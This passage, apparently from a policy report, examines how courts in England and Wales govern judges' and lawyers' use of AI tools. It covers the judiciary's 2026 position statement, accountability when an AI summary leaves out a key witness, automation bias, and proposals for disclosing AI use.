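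Sharp also warned of "system capture", in which courts come to depend on a few commercial products that outside companies update and judges can't inspect. She expected this to happen gradually, with standard summaries leading to standard risk scores and eventually to standard outcomes. She gave no example from an English court, so this is a forecast. She also thought the courts were so short of resources that it would be irresponsible not to use AI for tasks such as listing, transcription and reviewing disclosure, but she objected to using it as a substitute for public investment.

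Judges would have less reason to worry about a government tool if they could test it themselves, refuse to use it, and find out when the supplier changed it. In October they set out how they planned to keep some of that control.

### The judges' own rules

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. It applies to tools used "by or on behalf of the judiciary", not to a barrister's own software, and guides senior judges in their work with HMCTS and the ministry.

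Its starting principle is that any use of AI must protect the integrity of the administration of justice. AI may support judges' decisions but not replace them. According to Scottish Legal News, this means AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A tool could therefore list what two witnesses said about the time, but the judge could not let it decide which witness was more reliable.

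The next principle is human oversight. *Judiciary to take “cautious but positive” approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reported that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work" and remains fully accountable for it. Read literally, this covers one-line summaries as well as draft rulings.

Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to the standard expected of business software and have no access to the web. These conditions reduce the risk of a leak, but a research assistant for judges would need its own up-to-date store of law because it could not look up new judgments online.

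A steering group chaired by the lead AI judge will assess the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use goes ahead. This review is the judges' main protection against the ministry introducing a tool they don't want. Listing is a judicial responsibility, so the listing tool should need the group's approval too. However, neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News mentioned listing among the pilots that shaped the statement. Those pilots covered summaries, transcription, redaction, plain-language writing, administration, chronologies and document analysis.

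The statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which also covers clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. Under the guidance, judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world. If they disclose private information by accident, they should tell their leadership judge and the Judicial Office. They must check the accuracy of any AI output before relying on it, watch for bias, and take personal responsibility for everything produced in their name.

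The guidance lists summarising, planning presentations and administrative work such as emails as potentially useful tasks. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research into law that the judge can't verify independently. A year later, the judges' own pilots included document analysis. This is compatible with the guidance, because the warning about analysis concerned public chatbots, but a judge who had read only the guidance could easily be unsure what an approved tool is for.

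A good summary could help a judge find her way around 800 pages of documents, but it would save her only limited time because she must still read them.

In the criminal courts, the judges also have to agree rules with other organisations. The Criminal Courts Improvement Group, which the Senior Presiding Judge chairs, brings together the main criminal justice agencies. By July it had agreed that AI must assist human decision-making and not replace it, and that "strong guardrails", transparency requirements and strict rules on confidentiality and data were needed. The published version of this agreement is a single sentence, which doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or a means of enforcement.

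| Rules | Who they cover | How binding they are |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights and data protection law | Public bodies, including courts | Law |
| Duty to check AI research, as set out in Ayinde | Barristers and solicitors | Professional duty, which courts and regulators enforce |
| Position Statement | Judges, and officials who work with them on AI | Judicial policy |
| AI Guidance | Judges and their support staff | Advice, although parts of it use the word "must" |
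| Improvement group's guardrails | The agencies in the group | Agreement in principle |
| HMCTS principles | HMCTS | The agency's own policy |

A defendant very probably could not overturn a conviction just by showing that a judge had ignored one of the last four. The defendant would also have to show that this made the trial unfair or the conviction unsafe.

### How judges already use AI

Judges have two secure AI systems, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). One is a version of Microsoft Copilot that every judge can use, and HMCTS and the ministry built the other in-house. Birss said in his April speech that the judiciary and its officials helped produce both systems (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026).

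Birss uses Copilot to find internal inconsistencies in judgments he has already written. He has clarified his wording as a result, though he doesn't always agree with Copilot. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reported his view that a clerk could do a similar job, but that AI takes seconds. He also said it would be "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI for citing a case that doesn't exist.

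Birss reaches his decision before he gives the judgment to the software, which is a safeguard because a bad suggestion can then only affect the editing. A judge who starts with an AI summary runs a bigger risk of anchoring on it. Sharp's concern about "hidden dependencies" applies much more to the summary than to Birss's check.

Some judges, particularly in family cases, use AI to anonymise judgments. The judge writes the judgment as usual and the software suggests what to remove. Birss said the software had flagged combinations of details that could identify someone even without a name. For instance, a neighbour might work out who a child is from a village, a rare illness and the date of a car crash.

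In August 2025, a tax tribunal judge went further by using AI to summarise the documents in a dispute over disclosure, and he said so in his decision (McNall, 2025, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*). *AI use in the courts* (Whittaker) explains that the judge considered the case well suited to AI because it was a discrete procedural question that he could decide on the papers. He had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest, whereas a contested Crown Court trial usually involves both.

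The Lady Chief Justice supports this gradual approach. In the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Annual evidence session with the Lady Chief Justice* (2026), she called herself "cautiously positive" about AI and said she considered it irreversible. She saw opportunities in every type of court and thought England and Wales was handling AI better than nearly any other jurisdiction. But she warned against assuming that better technology would reduce the need for courtrooms.

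Ministers want to move faster. Rose quoted Sackman as saying that top law firms should not arrive at a court "stuck in the analogue age". Sackman's argument is strong where lawyers can use AI to search and produce far more material than a judge can read unaided. It is less persuasive for criminal work, where many lawyers depend on legal aid fees and don't have cutting-edge software either.

Senior lawyers disagree about how far AI should eventually take over judges' work. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, accepts AI for summarising large cases but thinks it should never replace human judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026), then Master of the Rolls, expected machines to inform or direct routine judicial decisions, at first with the agreement of both sides.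 His main example was calculating compensation for injuries. He warned that courts with many waiting cases would be under pressure to use machine decisions without properly asking whether they suited the type of case. The Crown Court has such a backlog, though neither ministers nor judges have proposed letting AI decide its cases.

### Following one mistake

In the pub stabbing example, an assistant summarises the papers for the defence barrister and leaves out the taxi driver, who may have picked up the defendant before the attack. The barrister relies on the summary, so she never asks for the taxi firm's booking records or calls the driver as a witness. The judge doesn't notice the gap. The jury hears only the barmaid's account of when the defendant left, and convicts him.

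The barrister is the easiest person to hold responsible. She had the driver's statement and a duty to prepare the case properly, so her regulator could discipline her. Her client could also try to sue her for negligence, but a court would be unlikely to let the claim proceed while his conviction stood.

If the judge used an AI summary herself, she should have read the underlying documents, and she is responsible for what she tells the jury. But it is not her job to run the defence, and people generally can't sue a judge over a decision in court. The prosecution may have met its obligations by handing over the statement.

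Responsibility for the software is much less clear. HMCTS promises "clear lines of accountability" for its AI systems, as O'Reilly explained, but the ministry has not announced who would answer for a fault in the legal assistants. The supplier's liability would depend largely on a contract the defendant has never seen. In practice, most of the blame would fall on the barrister, who has no control over the software's design. That is defensible, since the barrister is best placed to catch the mistake, but it gives the ministry and the supplier less reason to prevent further mistakes.

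The defendant might never learn that anyone had used AI. Under the judicial guidance, judges don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Lawyers who use AI responsibly normally don't need to tell the court either, though this depends on context. The barrister might tell her client, but she has no particular reason to if she doesn't know that the summary was incomplete.

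He would need permission from the Court of Appeal to appeal, and the court must then decide whether the conviction is unsafe. His new lawyers would show that the driver's statement was in the papers, explain what the driver and the booking records could have added, and argue that the jury might have reached a different verdict. They wouldn't have to prove that AI caused the problem.

The court would want to know why the defence had not used this evidence at the trial. Barristers sometimes choose not to call a witness who might do more harm than good under cross-examination. A saved copy of the summary would help show that the omission was an oversight and not a tactic. The defendant would probably have to give up some of the confidentiality of his dealings with his old lawyers to use the summary.

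If nobody kept the summary, asking the assistant afterwards why it left out the driver would be little use. As Sharp pointed out, an explanation a model generates later may not be the reason for its original output.

An error in the judge's directions to the jury would be easier to prove, because the court records those directions. If an AI summary only affected how she understood the case, there might be no record of the error. Either way, an appeal depends on somebody rereading the file and noticing the taxi driver.

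### What the law adds

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies in English courts through the Human Rights Act 1998, gives everyone facing a criminal charge the right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Vos called the question of whether a machine could ever be such a tribunal "massively difficult", but it doesn't arise while people make the decisions.

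Fairness could become an issue sooner, for example if a judge relied on an AI summary that the defence had never seen. A court would look at the whole trial, so one undisclosed summary would not automatically make it unfair. The same article also requires a trial within a reasonable time. A defendant who has waited three years therefore has a fair-trial complaint too, which supports using any tool that actually shortens the wait.

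Data protection law offers limited help. Sharp explained that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article 22 rules on significant decisions based solely on automated processing. People affected by such a decision have the right to be told about it, make representations, contest it and have a human intervene. But a decision counts as solely automated only if no person was meaningfully involved. A barrister who reads a summary and plans the defence is involved, and so is a judge who approves a trial date proposed by the listing tool. It is doubtful whether a listing officer who accepted 200 suggestions in ten minutes would be meaningfully involved.

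The public register of government algorithms is also limited. Central government departments and some other public bodies must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly affects the public, so the ministry would very probably have to register the legal assistants and the listing tool. A record would show the defendant that a tool existed and roughly how it worked, but not whether anyone had used it in his case. Records can also be published late, as with Justice Transcribe.

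### Whether a human check is enough

Ministers, judges and HMCTS all rely on the same safeguard, which is that a person checks the output. It works well if the checks are independent. Suppose a defence lawyer, a prosecutor and a judge would each notice four out of five important omissions. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that all three miss one is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent

If the prosecutor and the judge trust the defence lawyer's check, the chance rises to 20 per cent. If all three work from the same summary and nobody opens the papers, they will miss every fact it leaves out. Adding people doesn't help much unless they read the papers themselves.

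Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system that seems technical and neutral, makes people less likely to check its output independently. Sharp considered this bias especially dangerous in judges. In the fireworks extradition case, several checks failed in a row. An omission like the missing taxi driver would be harder to catch than a false citation.

One case isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and successful checks rarely make the news. In Ayinde, the council's solicitor did catch the false citations. But Sargeant found no evaluation of human oversight for any tool in use in the UK, so the claim that a person will catch the errors is still largely an assumption.

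People may also get worse at checking AI's work over time. In a study of judges' views of AI, summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, the concerns included incorrect summaries and the loss of skills. If junior judges rely on AI, they may never develop the skills to check it. Reading hundreds of full case files gives people a sense of what one should contain, so a barrister or judge who has mostly read summaries may not notice when a summary leaves out a taxi driver who appears in the file.

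This strengthens the Criminal Bar Association's call for training. Its vice chair, Andrew Thomas KC, told the Law Gazette that there were plenty of examples of lawyers and judges who had "come unstuck" by relying on AI-drafted documents without checking them. He wanted "checks and balances" as well as education. Most lawyers have already heard that AI makes mistakes, so a warning is unlikely to be enough. Good training would have to change how people work, perhaps by having them read the main witness statements and write down the issues before they open the summary.

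Training also costs money. The Judicial College trains judges in the use of AI, but the Lady Chief Justice told the Lords committee that the college was under "an enormous amount of pressure". In their July response to Leveson, the judges supported several other training proposals only if the college had sufficient funding.

### Whether people should have to disclose AI use

Critics of the present rules argue that a defendant can't challenge something he doesn't know about. Legal Futures' *AI users in justice system should be under duty to act responsibly* describes research that called for transparency and for a duty on everyone who creates or uses these tools. The Philippine Supreme Court's rules for the judiciary go further. According to the law firm Cruz Marcelo, people who have to disclose AI use there must give the tool and version, its purpose, and the extent of its use and of human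 control, and must confirm that they have kept the output in case of a later inquiry. In the pub case, a saved output would help an appeal more than a general statement that the barrister had used AI.

The main objection is that a duty to disclose every use of AI would soon become meaningless. Search engines and word processors contain AI, so lawyers would add the same sentence to every document. A detailed declaration could also reveal how the defence was preparing its case.

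The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, largely accepted that lawyers should not have to make declarations about AI use. In October, Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts “should have to declare AI use”* (2026) reported the Council's final recommendations. Lawyers would not have to declare AI help with documents such as written arguments, as long as a named lawyer took professional responsibility for them. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, so that the evidence stayed in their own words. Experts would have to give enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. In November, So's *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (2026) reported that a judge had given experts a similar instruction.

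These proposals are for civil cases and would not apply in the Crown Court. If the criminal courts adopted the same declaration for witnesses, it would immediately cause problems for police forces that want to follow Hertfordshire in using language models to write witness statements. Criminal juries often have to decide whether to believe a witness, so the case for protecting the witness's own words is at least as strong in criminal cases as in civil ones.

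A narrower duty would avoid most of the objections. The court could give both sides any AI summary of the evidence that a judge intends to use, and the prosecution could disclose any AI tool used to select which material a person would read. The court and the prosecution would keep the AI outputs until the time for an appeal had passed. Defence lawyers would still have to check their own AI research, but they could keep it private.
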